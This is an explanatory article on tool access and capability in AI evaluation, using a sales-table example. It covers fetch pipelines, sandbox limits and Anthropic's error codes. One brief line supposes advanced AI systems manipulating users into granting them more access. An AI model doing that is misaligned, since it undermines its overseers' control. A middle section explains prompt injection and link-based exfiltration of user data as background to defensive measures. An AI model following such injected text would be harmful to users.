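# Why a language model can process pasted data but fail to fetch it: tool access and capability in AI evaluation

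## What happens when a model is asked to fetch data instead of being given it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The AI assistants most people use combine such a model with software that connects it to web pages, files, databases and code. In AI evaluation, a tester gives one of these systems an input and grades the output. The connection to outside data makes grading harder. When an assistant gets a question about a web page wrong, the model may have misread the page or never received it, and the tester often cannot tell which from the answer alone. The difference matters because a misreading reflects the model's own ability, while a missing page may result from a network setting that an administrator could quickly change.

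Suppose a company publishes its first-quarter sales on a web page, in thousands of dollars:

| Region | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 135 | 150 |
| South | 90 | 80 | 110 |
| West | 200 | 210 | 195 |

A user copies the table into a chat and asks which region sold the most and how much all three sold in total. West sold the most, with 605, and the total is 1,290. Any current model can answer this easily. The user then opens a new chat and asks the same question, but gives only a link to the page. The assistant may fetch the page and answer as before, say that it cannot open links, or give a total that is not based on the page.

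The result looks strangest when the assistant has a code tool, which lets the model write a short program and see its output. When the table is pasted in, the model copies the nine numbers into a few lines of Python, and the program returns their total, 1,290. If the model is given only the link, it writes an equally competent program to download the page, but the program fails because the machine it runs on has no network connection.

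Some companies design their products so that a model can process data it is given but cannot fetch data from the internet. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* describes an environment for its Claude models that can process CSV and Excel files but has no internet access. Such an environment is a sandbox, an isolated place where a model's tool calls run with set limits on files, network and resources. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* gives the same limit for ChatGPT's Python environment and advises users to upload the data or connect a source before asking for an analysis.

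An assistant whose sandbox has no network access may still be able to fetch data with another tool. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for twenty years of Los Angeles air quality data. ChatGPT found an Excel file on the web, used a separate download tool to save it into the sandbox, and then parsed it with Python. Code inside the sandbox still could not make outbound requests, so whether ChatGPT could download a file depended on which tool the model picked.

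### What a model receives and what it produces

The model itself never connects to the internet in any of these cases. It receives text (many models also accept images) and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, says that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls.

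Everything the model can use from the current task has to be in its context window, the text it can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory, as distinct from the text the model was trained on. The window holds the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, the descriptions of its tools and the results those tools return. Its size is measured in tokens, which are short chunks of text. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500, so the sales page would fit hundreds of times over. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. A pasted table and a fetched table both end up as text in the window, but they get there in different ways.

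To get outside data, a model writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the prompts and tools, controls which tool calls go ahead, runs them, and returns the results. Some writers call it a scaffold. Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but it also notes a broader usage in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader usage is more useful for testing because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent (a model that acts through tools) means evaluating the model and the harness together.

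Users rarely see this division of labour, so to them it looks as if the model visited the page and read it. A developer can run the tools on their own computers. The model then receives only a description of each tool and whatever result the developer's code sends back. For web search, web fetch and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and several searches may take place before any response reaches the developer's application.

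Stripped of its punctuation, and adapted from the format that Anthropic documents, a request for the sales page and the result that answers it look roughly like this:

```
REQUEST (written by the model)
  id:       fetch-1
  tool:     web_fetch
  address:  shop.example/sales

RESULT (returned by the harness)
  answers:    fetch-1
  address:    shop.example/sales
  retrieved:  5 December 2026, 10:30
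  text:       First-quarter sales, thousands of dollars
              Region  January  February  March
              North   120      135       150
              South   90       80        110
              West    200      210       195
```

The request is only text. If no harness were there to pick it up, it would sit in the reply and nothing would happen.

### The eight steps of a fetch

Between the user's link and the answer, eight things have to go right.

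1. *The harness lists the tool in the context.* The listing gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the top of the context, and so use up part of the window. It recommends starting with fewer than about 20 tools, because models choose more accurately from a short list. A model with no fetch tool on its list has nothing to call.

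2. *The model decides to call it.* "Decides" means here that the model's next output is a tool call and not an ordinary reply. According to Anthropic, Claude fetches when a request points at a specific page and answers general questions directly, so the sales link ought to trigger a fetch. Developers can also take the choice away from the model: OpenAI offers one setting that forces a call and another that rules calls out.

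3. *The model writes valid arguments.* For a fetch this is mostly the address, and one wrong character can lead to a different page or to none. OpenAI has a "strict" mode that makes every call fit the declared format. That ensures there is some text in the address field. It can't ensure that the address is the right one.

4. *The harness checks permission.* A permission is a rule about whether a given call may run, sometimes only after the user has agreed. It is easy to confuse with the sandbox. In the documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, Anthropic separates the two: permission settles whether a call runs, and isolation limits what the call can reach once it is running. For its fetch tool, Anthropic lets developers restrict the sites, and the tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The user's own link meets that second condition.

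5. *The tool runs.* A fetch tool contacts the site and takes what the site sends. A program in a code sandbox gets only as far as the sandbox allows, and this is where the download in the sales example fails, after the harness has let the call through. How far the sandbox reaches is often a setting. In the Claude apps, Anthropic turns on network access for code on individual plans, so that Claude can install packages from approved sources, and leaves it off by default on Team plans. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in the cloud with the internet off unless the customer enables it. The same model can have a different reach on two accounts.

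6. *The harness converts the result and perhaps shortens it.* A web page arrives as markup, with menus and footers around the part anyone wants. The fetch tool passes on text, extracts the text from PDFs and cuts off whatever exceeds a length limit, if the developer has set one. A cut in the wrong place would remove the West row. In a newer version of the tool, Anthropic lets Claude write code that filters the page before it enters the context window. The filter saves tokens, but it also means that the model picks out the relevant part of a page it has not yet read.

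7. *The model reads the result.* The harness adds the text to the conversation and calls the model again. Since the model kept nothing from the previous call, the harness sends the whole conversation over again: the question, the request and now the result. The model then has to pick out the table from whatever surrounds it.

8. *The model reasons and answers.* It compares the regions, adds the numbers and replies. If something is missing it can write another tool call instead, and the process goes back to the second step.

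When a fetch fails partway, the model usually gets an error message instead of the page. Anthropic's fetch tool returns the error inside a response that is otherwise marked successful, so the application gets no connection error. The model has to read the message and decide what to do next.

When a user pastes in data, the model has to do only the last two steps, reading and reasoning. The user has already done the rest, mostly without noticing. They found the page and opened it in a browser, perhaps with a login that the assistant lacks. The browser ran any scripts the page needed to display its figures, which Anthropic's fetch tool does not do. The user then copied twelve cells and their headings as text, without the menus. A model that handles the pasted table well has shown that it can do the arithmetic, but not that it can find the page, load it and extract the data itself.

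Uploading a file falls between pasting and linking. The user has still found and supplied the data, but the file may be in the sandbox rather than the context window, in which case the model has to write code to open it. Most of the eight steps then apply again, though the model doesn't need network access.

### Why small losses add up

Each of these steps can be quite reliable and the whole still disappoint. Take an invented but generous figure: each of the seven steps before the answer succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all seven succeed is

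0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

So in about three runs out of ten, the model starts its answer with no table, the wrong table or part of one. When the table is pasted in, the model only has to read it before answering, and it does so correctly in 95% of runs. Its arithmetic is equally good in both cases. A tester who looked only at the final scores would see a drop of about 25 points and might well attribute it to weaker reasoning.

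Longer tasks are less likely to succeed. If the sales figures were spread over three pages, the model would still need to list the tool only once, but it would repeat the other six steps for each page. That makes 19 steps before the answer, and if each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. For the single fetch to succeed 95% of the time, each of its seven steps would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time. Anthropic uses the same kind of calculation for repeated attempts at one task, where an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time.

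The result is fairly sensitive to the simplifying assumption that the steps fail independently. A vague tool description can spoil both the decision to call the tool and the arguments passed to it, so failures tend to occur in the same runs. If all seven steps kept their 95% success rate but always failed in the same runs, the whole sequence would succeed 95% of the time. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, it would succeed 65% of the time, since seven losses of 5% add up to 35%. Simple multiplication gives 70%, near the bottom of that range. A tester can avoid the assumption by measuring each step's success rate only among runs that completed all the earlier steps. Multiplying those rates gives the exact overall success rate.

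The simple calculation also leaves out retries. A model that reads an error message can correct the address and try again. If every failed step got one retry with a fresh 95% chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time, and all seven would succeed about 98% of the time instead of 70%. But a retry helps only if the failure was due to chance or to a mistake the model can fix. In a sandbox with no network connection, every download attempt will fail.

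### Four kinds of failure

The best way to classify a failed run is to ask what would have fixed it. An access failure comes from a block or limit that no correct tool call within the rules could have overcome. In the sales example, this happens when the model's only tool is a code sandbox without a network. The model's download program is correct, but no program could download the data from that sandbox.

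The diagnosis changes if the same model also has a working download tool, as ChatGPT had in Willison's test. If the model keeps sending download programs to the sandbox and never tries the tool that would have fetched the page, that is a tool-use failure. This means failing to call, direct, repeat or stop using a tool that works and is permitted. Fetching the company's home page and giving up before reaching the sales page would also be a tool-use failure.

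In a reasoning failure, the model has the information it needs in its context window but still gives a wrong answer. For example, it might have all nine numbers but leave out March and report a total of 835. This is a reasoning failure whether the user pasted the numbers or a tool fetched them. If the harness had cut off the West row, a wrong total would not count as a reasoning failure in this sense, because the model would not have had all the numbers it needed.

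An infrastructure failure is a fault in the test setup, such as a crashed sandbox, an outage at the model's provider or a rate limit. For example, the model requests the right page with a tool that normally works, but the sandbox crashes before the table comes back, and the tester records a wrong answer. When the tester runs the same test an hour later with nothing changed, the model gives the correct answer, 1,290.

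## Can a model have an ability that it has no means to use?

A model writes a correct program to download the sales page, but the program fails because the model's only tool is a code sandbox without network access. Its user would say that the model can't fetch web pages, while its developer, who has seen the same model fetch pages on other accounts, would say that it can.

Philosophers ask the same question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally well-trained tennis players, one at the service line with a racquet and ball, and the other miles from any court with neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. The same entry separates narrow abilities, which depend only on how someone is made, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings.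 Two perfect duplicates of a person would share every narrow ability. Language models can actually be duplicated, and when one copy runs on an account with network access and another on an account without it, they have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London group that evaluates AI systems, drew a similar distinction for AI in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). They start from a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment offers it, such as internet access. The psychologist J. J. Gibson had used the word for what things allow people to do with them, as an apple allows eating.

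A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a trained system in cold storage, not loaded on any computer. It can't chat with anyone, but it has the absolute capability to be a chatbot. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that could browse the web but has no internet access has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual capability. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do with affordances it could get for itself from its current situation. Their example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers. If it could browse the web, it could use an online calculator, so six-digit addition would be a reachable capability.

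To relate the three, let B(F) be the set of things a system can do with affordances F, and let F₀ be the affordances it has now.

- Contextual capabilities = B(F₀)
- Reachable capabilities = all of B(F), for every F the system could get to from F₀
- Absolute capabilities = all of B(F), for every possible F

Giving the system a new tool changes F₀, so its contextual capabilities grow and its reachable ones may grow too. Its absolute capabilities stay the same, because they already covered every possible F, including the one with the new tool. Absolute capabilities can grow during training, even while the model can do very little. A model training offline on a fixed body of text can only predict the next piece of text at that moment, but its absolute capabilities may be growing fast. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review changes to a system's affordances, because a new affordance can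 make the system more dangerous even if the model stays the same.

For the sales table, take the ability to fetch the page with a tool call of the model's own and then total the figures.

| Set-up | Contextual? | Reachable? | Absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, sandbox without a network, nobody will change the setting | No | No | Yes |
| Capable model, same sandbox, the user will turn the network on if asked | No | Yes | Yes |
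| Capable model, working fetch tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working fetch tool, but a model that cannot write a usable request for any tool | No | No | No |

In both the top and bottom rows, the user gets no answer. The two rows differ only in the last column, which shows whether the remedy is to change a setting or use a better model.

The second row assumes that asking a person counts as a way of getting an affordance, and that seems a fair reading of the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which uses the same notion of affordances, even considers advanced systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of them. Asking a user to turn on the network is a harmless way of getting an affordance from a person.

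The definition of "absolute capability" allows any help at all, so the term covers more than what a model can do on its own. For example, six-digit addition is within the absolute capabilities of a model that can't add but could use a calculator. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists access to tools as an affordance and counts other AI models among the tools. On that reading, the absolute capabilities of a weak model that can forward questions to a strong one include nearly everything the strong one can do. Without some limit on which help counts, the term can't be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones.

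### What it means for a model to "try"

Absolute capability also concerns conditions that may never arise, so testers need a way to test for it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an analysis that also serves as a test procedure. Roughly, a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Philosophers call this a conditional analysis and have defended versions of it for human abilities since the early twentieth century.

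Harding and Sharadin build their definition from a simpler proposal, which they think most machine-learning practitioners hold: a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. The problem is that a model can meet this standard by coincidence. They imagine a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but this is not evidence that it can add. To rule out such cases, they say that a model can do X when there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.

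"Trying" in this sense involves no will or desire. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters something in the input that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. For example, the tester could raise West's March figure in the pasted table from 195 to 205, and a model that is adding should then answer 1,300 instead of 1,290. Asking for the "sum" instead of the "total" should make no difference. A model that had memorised 1,290 from its training data would still answer 1,290 after the figure changed, so the tester would not count that answer as an attempt at addition.

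The full procedure is to ask the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discard any responses that were not attempts, and see whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set. The fewer attempts are left, the weaker the conclusion. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish the ability, but repeated failure may only mean that the tester never found the right conditions.

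This partly limits which help counts. If a harness opened every link automatically and pasted the page into the context window, the model's output would be directed at adding, not at fetching, and it would get credit only for adding. The weak model that forwards questions to a strong one is harder to exclude. Its answers change when the figures change and stay the same when the wording changes, as they would if it were adding the figures itself. Harding and Sharadin accept that a purely behavioural test can't separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. In this case, a tester could at least read the log of tool calls or remove the strong model.

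### When the tool is off

Under this analysis, whether a model has an ability without its tool depends on what counts as a background condition. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. Everything else is background: the software that cuts text into tokens, the method of choosing a token from the scores, the standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the documentation for plug-ins, and any outside system that runs the model's code. To test a claim about what the model can do in general, the tester may vary all of these to find the best combination. For a claim about one deployment, the tester holds fixed whatever the user can't change, which in a web application is usually everything except the prompt.

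Their closest case to a switched-off tool is a perfect content filter, which blocks every output of some harmful kind before anyone sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the deployment-specific one, because the filter "masks" the ability. The term "mask" comes from work on dispositions such as fragility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a crystal glass stuffed with packing foam is as fragile as before, even though it would survive a blow.

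A missing network connection masks the ability to fetch in the same way, provided that the ability exists. The model has the ability only if, under some conditions with the network on, it reliably fetches what it tries to fetch. Until someone has run that test, or one similar enough to justify the inference, the claim that the model could fetch if given access is only a prediction.

A well-known problem with conditional analyses is that they can attribute an ability to someone who is unable to choose to use it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but the aversion stops him from ever choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. The equivalent in the sales example is a model that has a working fetch tool but always replies that it cannot open links. It would get the page if it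 called the tool, so on the simple conditional analysis it has an ability that no user will ever see.

Harding and Sharadin encounter this problem with a hypothetical model that training has completely stopped from attempting hate speech. They mention that one could require a suitable action to be practically available to the model, which they would measure by how likely the model is to produce it. They also say that it often makes sense to report how often a model tries. For tool use, reporting attempts is probably more practical. Suppose one model tries to fetch in only half of its runs but succeeds in 98% of those, while another always tries but gets the address wrong half the time. Their overall scores would be almost the same, but a developer would have to fix different problems.

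### The skill of using tools

Fetching data takes skill as well as access. The model has to find the right page or write a database query that returns the right rows, notice when a result is incomplete, and try another route after an error. Processing a pasted table requires none of these skills. The tennis player without a racquet can serve because she has practised serving, while someone who has only kept score lacks that ability, even if they are good at arithmetic. A score on pasted data is therefore not the model's "raw capability", and a tester can't blame the environment for every point the model loses when it has to fetch the data itself.

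*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing part "harness-use capability". It includes constructing actions, using feedback, recovering from errors and stopping at the right time. It also depends on the harness, since an interface that is easy for one model may be hard for another. A harness that is too demanding can hide what a model could otherwise do, and a very supportive one can do part of the task for it.

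One reply to the objection is to split capability into parts and count skill with tools as one of the model's capabilities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* includes "capabilities to use tools" in its list of model capabilities and puts access to tools in a separate list of affordances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a more systematic version, in which evaluators rate how much each test item demands on several dimensions and then estimate how much of each demand a model can meet. This produces a profile instead of a single score. The pasted sales table demands a little reading and arithmetic. The link adds demands for search and error recovery, and a model might be strong on the first pair and weak on the second. Such a profile can explain why a particular run failed and predict how the model will do on a task that nobody has tried yet.

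The other reply is to ascribe such capabilities only to the model and harness together. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and holds that the harness determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that testers should not treat a single score for a model and its harness together as a measure of the model.

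The best argument for this reply is that the contributions of model and harness may not simply add up. In an invented example, two models each use two harnesses, and the figures are the percentage of runs that end normally and deliver something a grader can mark, whether right or wrong:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75 |

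On average the two harnesses are equally good, so the averages predict that Model 1 will complete 80% of its runs with either. In fact it completes 90% with X and 70% with Y. Zhang and colleagues call the difference an interaction residual and calculate it as

residual = pair's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average,

which for Model 1 with Harness X is 90 − 80 − 75 + 75 = 10. If every residual were zero, a tester could measure models and harnesses separately and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues crossed four harnesses with four models on six benchmarks and collected 52,168 runs, counting some further reference systems and stress tests. Residuals for the same pairing changed sign from one benchmark to another, and the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model.

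But the same results also suggest that some skill in using harnesses belongs to the model rather than to the whole system, because one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, had a consistently high rate of valid completion with all four harnesses. How much of that skill carries over between harnesses may depend on training. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that developers now post-train models (train them further after they have learned to predict text) with particular harnesses, so a model's skill with tools may partly be skill with its own developer's tools.

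The boundary of a model is partly a matter of convention. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts and databases that the model draws on as parts of the system, but they also list scaffolding among the factors that determine the system's affordances. Moving the sales table into such a database would therefore change the system, and possibly its absolute capabilities, while putting the table behind a fetch tool would change only its affordances. Harding and Sharadin say that their own boundary is largely conventional. They suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed, and treating very complex scaffolding as creating a new model.

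So the choice between the two replies should depend on what someone needs to know. A company deciding whether to give an assistant to its sales staff needs a result for the whole system, with the tools and settings the staff will have. A separate arithmetic score is no use to it if the assistant never gets the figures. But a result for the whole system is little help in predicting what will happen if the company changes the harness, and even less help in predicting what outsiders could do with the same model and better tools. A developer trying to fix a failure, or a regulator assessing a model that thousands of companies will build on, needs separate results for each part of the system.

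### Three complete claims

On either view, "the model can total the company's first-quarter sales" is not yet a claim that anyone can check. It lacks the access conditions. Here are three ways to complete it:

1. When the nine monthly figures are in its context window as text and it has no tools, the model reliably gives the correct total.
2. When it has only the link, a working fetch tool and permission to open the page, the model, running in a named version of a named harness, reliably gets the figures and gives the correct total.
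3. On this company's account as it stands today, where the only tool is a code sandbox with no network, the assistant can total the sales if a user uploads the file, but not if the user sends a link.

The first claim describes a supplied-data condition, a test that gives the model all the information it needs. The second describes an end-to-end condition, in which the model has to get the information with tools and then answer. The third is about contextual capability. All three can be true of one model, but the first and third can be true while the second is false if the model is poor at fetching even with network access. The claims also require different evidence. To test the first, a tester needs only a set of tables to paste. Testing the second takes repeated runs with the tool switched on. Half of the third can be checked without running the model, because an administrator can see in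 the account settings that the sandbox has no network access.

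## What can stop a fetch even when the model does everything right?

A model can choose the right tool and write the right address and still fail to get the sales page into its context window. The network connection may be missing, or the developer's code, the company's rules, the tool provider's servers or the website itself may prevent the fetch.

Many barriers produce an error message, which a tester can find in the log. Others let the page through with some of its text missing or out of date. These are harder to notice because the page looks normal until someone compares it with the original.

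### Tools, approvals and company rules

A fetch can't start if nobody has switched the tool on. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具* (the Chinese text of its web fetch page, from November 2026), the newest documentation, describes the tool as on by default in the Managed Agents product, but a developer who calls a Claude model directly has to add it to the request. Web access can also depend on which company supplies the model. When customers run Claude's desktop app through another company's cloud, Anthropic leaves web search to that company. Google's and Microsoft's platforms offer it, but Amazon Bedrock doesn't, so customers there need a replacement that comes with the app.

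Google's *URL context* documents a tool that Gemini models use to read links. It says developers can't use the tool in a request that also uses function calling, which lets them add tools of their own. Giving an assistant a calculator this way could therefore prevent it from opening the sales page.

Connectors, which link an assistant to outside services such as a company's file store, are controlled separately. For Claude Code, Anthropic lets administrators deploy a fixed set of connections, add connections to those users have set up, or filter which ones users may add. An employee may therefore be allowed to open a file in the company's store even though the assistant has no connection to that store.

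Even with the tool switched on, the harness may wait for a person to approve the call. Frequent requests can cause what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, where people who keep clicking "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. In an automated test, there may be nobody to click, so a call that a person would have approved never runs.

A company's rules about websites can also block a fetch. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a developer can list either the domains that Claude may reach or the ones it may not. If the developer allows only "shop.example/sales", web search covers the pages under that path. The fetch tool, however, compares only domains, so an entry that includes a path never matches. It would refuse every page, including those the developer meant to allow.

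A rule may also cover different tools than a tester expects. In the Chat and Cowork parts of the Claude app, Anthropic applies an organisation's list of allowed hosts to web fetch and shell commands, but not to web search or connectors. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of allowed domains applies to shell commands, while the fetch tool has its own permission rules. So a shell command might fail to download the sales page while the fetch tool succeeds on the same computer with the same model. A test of one tool therefore may not predict the result for the other.

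### Which addresses a model may fetch

Anthropic's rule lets the model fetch an address only if it has already appeared in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. An address that appears only in the model's own output, the developer's standing instructions, or the output of Anthropic's code container doesn't qualify.

A user might link to shop.example/sales/q1 and ask for the second quarter as well. A person would change "q1" to "q2" in the browser's address bar. If the model does the same, it gets an error even if the page is public, because it can only fetch an address that has turned up in a permitted place, such as a link on the first-quarter page or a search result. If a search would have found the page and the model never searched, this is a tool-use failure. If the model has no search tool and nothing links to the page, it is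 an access failure, since no correct call was available.

The rule is there to prevent leaks. A language model reads its instructions and its data in the same context window, so it may treat hostile text on a web page as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Web addresses make it more dangerous because they can carry information out, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Opening a link sends the full address to the website, which commonly logs it. If a hostile page got a model to put the user's email address into a link to the attacker's site and open it, the attacker could read the email address in the log. The user might never notice, because the request can happen in the background.

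Code sandboxes often have no network for much the same reason. Anthropic gives the example of a compromised agent that sends out SSH keys, the files programmers use to log in to other machines. Anthropic suggests that developers worried about leaks through the fetch tool limit the number of requests, restrict the domains or disable the tool entirely, so a missing fetch tool may be deliberate.

The address rule is weaker than Willison (2025) first thought, as he explained in *Claude API* when Anthropic released the tool. He had thought that the harness would accept only addresses from the user's own prompts, but wrote that "this isn't quite that smart". Applications often insert text from untrusted sources into what the system treats as a user message, and the rule also trusts the results of the developer's own tools. Still, he thought the rule's ban on addresses composed by the model gave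 the most protection, because the common attacks depend on composing one. He considered a list of allowed domains much stronger, provided that attackers can't use any listed domain to receive data, which he said was tricky to ensure.

When Willison tested ChatGPT in January 2026, he found a similar rule. He asked it to assemble an address and download from it, and the download tool returned an error because ChatGPT had not viewed that address earlier in the conversation. He thought this was safe but wondered whether an experienced attacker could get around it. Another of his 2026 posts, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in the design of Claude's fetch tool, which had previously impressed Willison, so the rule evidently lowers the risk without removing it.

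By November 2026, Anthropic had added an option, absent from its August documentation, that lets developers narrow the rule by excluding any of the permitted sources or only the results of particular tools. Excluding all tool results would leave only addresses from user messages. This is close to the design Willison first imagined, although untrusted text could still end up in those messages. This setting would also stop the model from opening a page it had just found by searching.

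OpenAI uses a different test for links that an agent opens automatically. It keeps an index of public web addresses, which its crawler collects without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If it isn't, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before loading the address. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site can forward visitors elsewhere.

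OpenAI also has a mechanism called Safe Url, which looks for requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, argues that these measures have made attacks more complex but have not solved the problem.

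These rules stop some harmless fetches. A sales page that went online this morning may not be in OpenAI's index yet. OpenAI acknowledges that overly strict site lists cause frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train people to click through without thinking, but it doesn't say in its post how many tasks fail as a result. The loss probably varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's rule doesn't stop someone who pastes the right link, but someone who wants figures from forty quarterly pages could lose most of them, even if the addresses follow an obvious pattern, unless a search or a link leads to each page.

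### Why a code tool can read a file it cannot download

A program in a sandbox can open a spreadsheet using only the sandbox's own disk, but downloading one requires a connection to another computer, even though the two actions can seem almost the same to a user.

When a user uploads a file for Claude's code tool, the application sends it to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic places it in the container (the sandboxed machine) where the code will run. The file is already on the disk when the model writes its program, and the program can read Excel files and PDFs with software Anthropic has preinstalled. If the user provides only a link, the program has no file to open.

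In one example in its documentation, OpenAI gives an agent a file containing the numbers 10, 20 and 30, turns off the network, and asks for the sum. The agent runs Python and writes the correct total, 60, to a new file.

That sandbox belongs to OpenAI's Agents API, where outgoing connections are on by default and the developer in this example chose to disable them. OpenAI's *Shell* documents a tool that runs commands in a container, with outgoing connections off by default. To allow them, an administrator has to put domains on the organisation's list, and the developer has to set a network policy in the request. The developer can narrow the administrator's list but not extend it. If the request names any domain that isn't on the list, the whole request fails.

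An organization's policy can block a fetch regardless of what the model writes. In a case posted on Microsoft Q&A (2026), a user of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, included a list of allowed sites in a request but received the error "the organization policy disables container network access".

On a restricted network, a fetch can also fail because the list of allowed hosts is incomplete. In the Agents API, a developer can limit the sandbox to named hosts, but must list subdomains and redirect destinations separately. If shop.example redirects to www.shop.example and only shop.example is listed, the download fails. Anthropic's domain filter includes subdomains automatically, so listing shop.example would be enough there.

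A container with "no network" may still have a limited connection. In Willison's tests, ChatGPT's container could install software packages through a special server that OpenAI runs. A tester who saw a package install might wrongly conclude that the container could also reach the sales page.

A model may have working fetch and code tools and still be unable to complete a task. Suppose the company publishes its sales as an Excel file and the user sends a link. Anthropic's fetch tool can reach the website but supports only text, HTML (the format of ordinary web pages) and PDF. The code tool can read Excel files but can't reach the website, so the model can't total the spreadsheet unless someone uploads it. ChatGPT has a separate download tool that solves this problem.

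### Logins, limits and file types

A request that passes all these rules may still fail at the website. A site recognises a logged-in user from data in the headers of each request the browser sends. In the Chat and Cowork parts of Claude's desktop app, Anthropic lets the model supply the address for a fetch but not the headers, so the model can't send login data that way. Gemini models can't use Google's link reader to read pages that require a login or a subscription, pages on private networks, or files in Google Docs or Google Sheets.

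Developers can sometimes give a system access to a protected page without revealing the password to the model. In OpenAI's hosted shell, the developer links a secret to an approved domain. The model receives only a placeholder, and other software inserts the real value when the request goes to that domain. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects an address that seems to contain a password, unless the user or the developer's instructions supplied it.

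Some sites that people can visit freely restrict automated visitors. A site's owner can list the pages that automated visitors should avoid in a file called robots.txt. Anthropic's fetch tool obeys this file, so the model can get an error for a page that the user can open in a browser.

Limits on the number of requests can stop a model that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic sets no default limit on fetches, but a developer can set one, and failed fetches count towards it. If the company spreads its sales over three pages and the developer allows three fetches, one temporary error uses up a fetch and leaves the model one page short. Google's link reader accepts up to 20 addresses in a request and up to 34 megabytes from each.

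Documentation isn't always a reliable guide to which file types work. In *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Raw*, the independent tester rhyannonjoy tried Google's link reader with Gemini 2.5 Flash in March 2026. The tool read YouTube links, which Google lists as unsupported, but failed in every run on a valid public PDF, which Google lists as supported. The tester used only one PDF and wanted to try others before drawing a firm conclusion.

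### Anthropic's ten error codes

When a fetch fails, Anthropic's tool returns one of ten error codes. The documentation defines each code but does not identify who could remove the block, so the last column is an inference.

| Code | Meaning | Who could remove the block |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_tool_input` | The address has the wrong form or doesn't start with http or https | The model, by writing a valid address |
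| `url_too_long` | The address has more than 250 characters | The user or the site's owner, by supplying a shorter one |
| `url_not_allowed` | A domain rule blocks the address, or Anthropic does because of a private address, robots.txt or a password the user did not supply | The developer or administrator for a domain rule; the site's owner for robots.txt; the user for a password; Anthropic for a private address |
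| `url_not_in_prior_context` | The address has not appeared in a permitted part of the conversation | The user, by sending it; the developer, by changing the permitted sources; the model, if a search would find it |
| `url_not_accessible` | The website returned an error | The site's owner, or the model if it had the wrong address |
| `too_many_requests` | Requests have exceeded the rate limit | The developer, by spacing them out, or Anthropic, by raising the limit |
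| `unsupported_content_type` | The file is not text, HTML or PDF | The user or the site's owner, by supplying another format |
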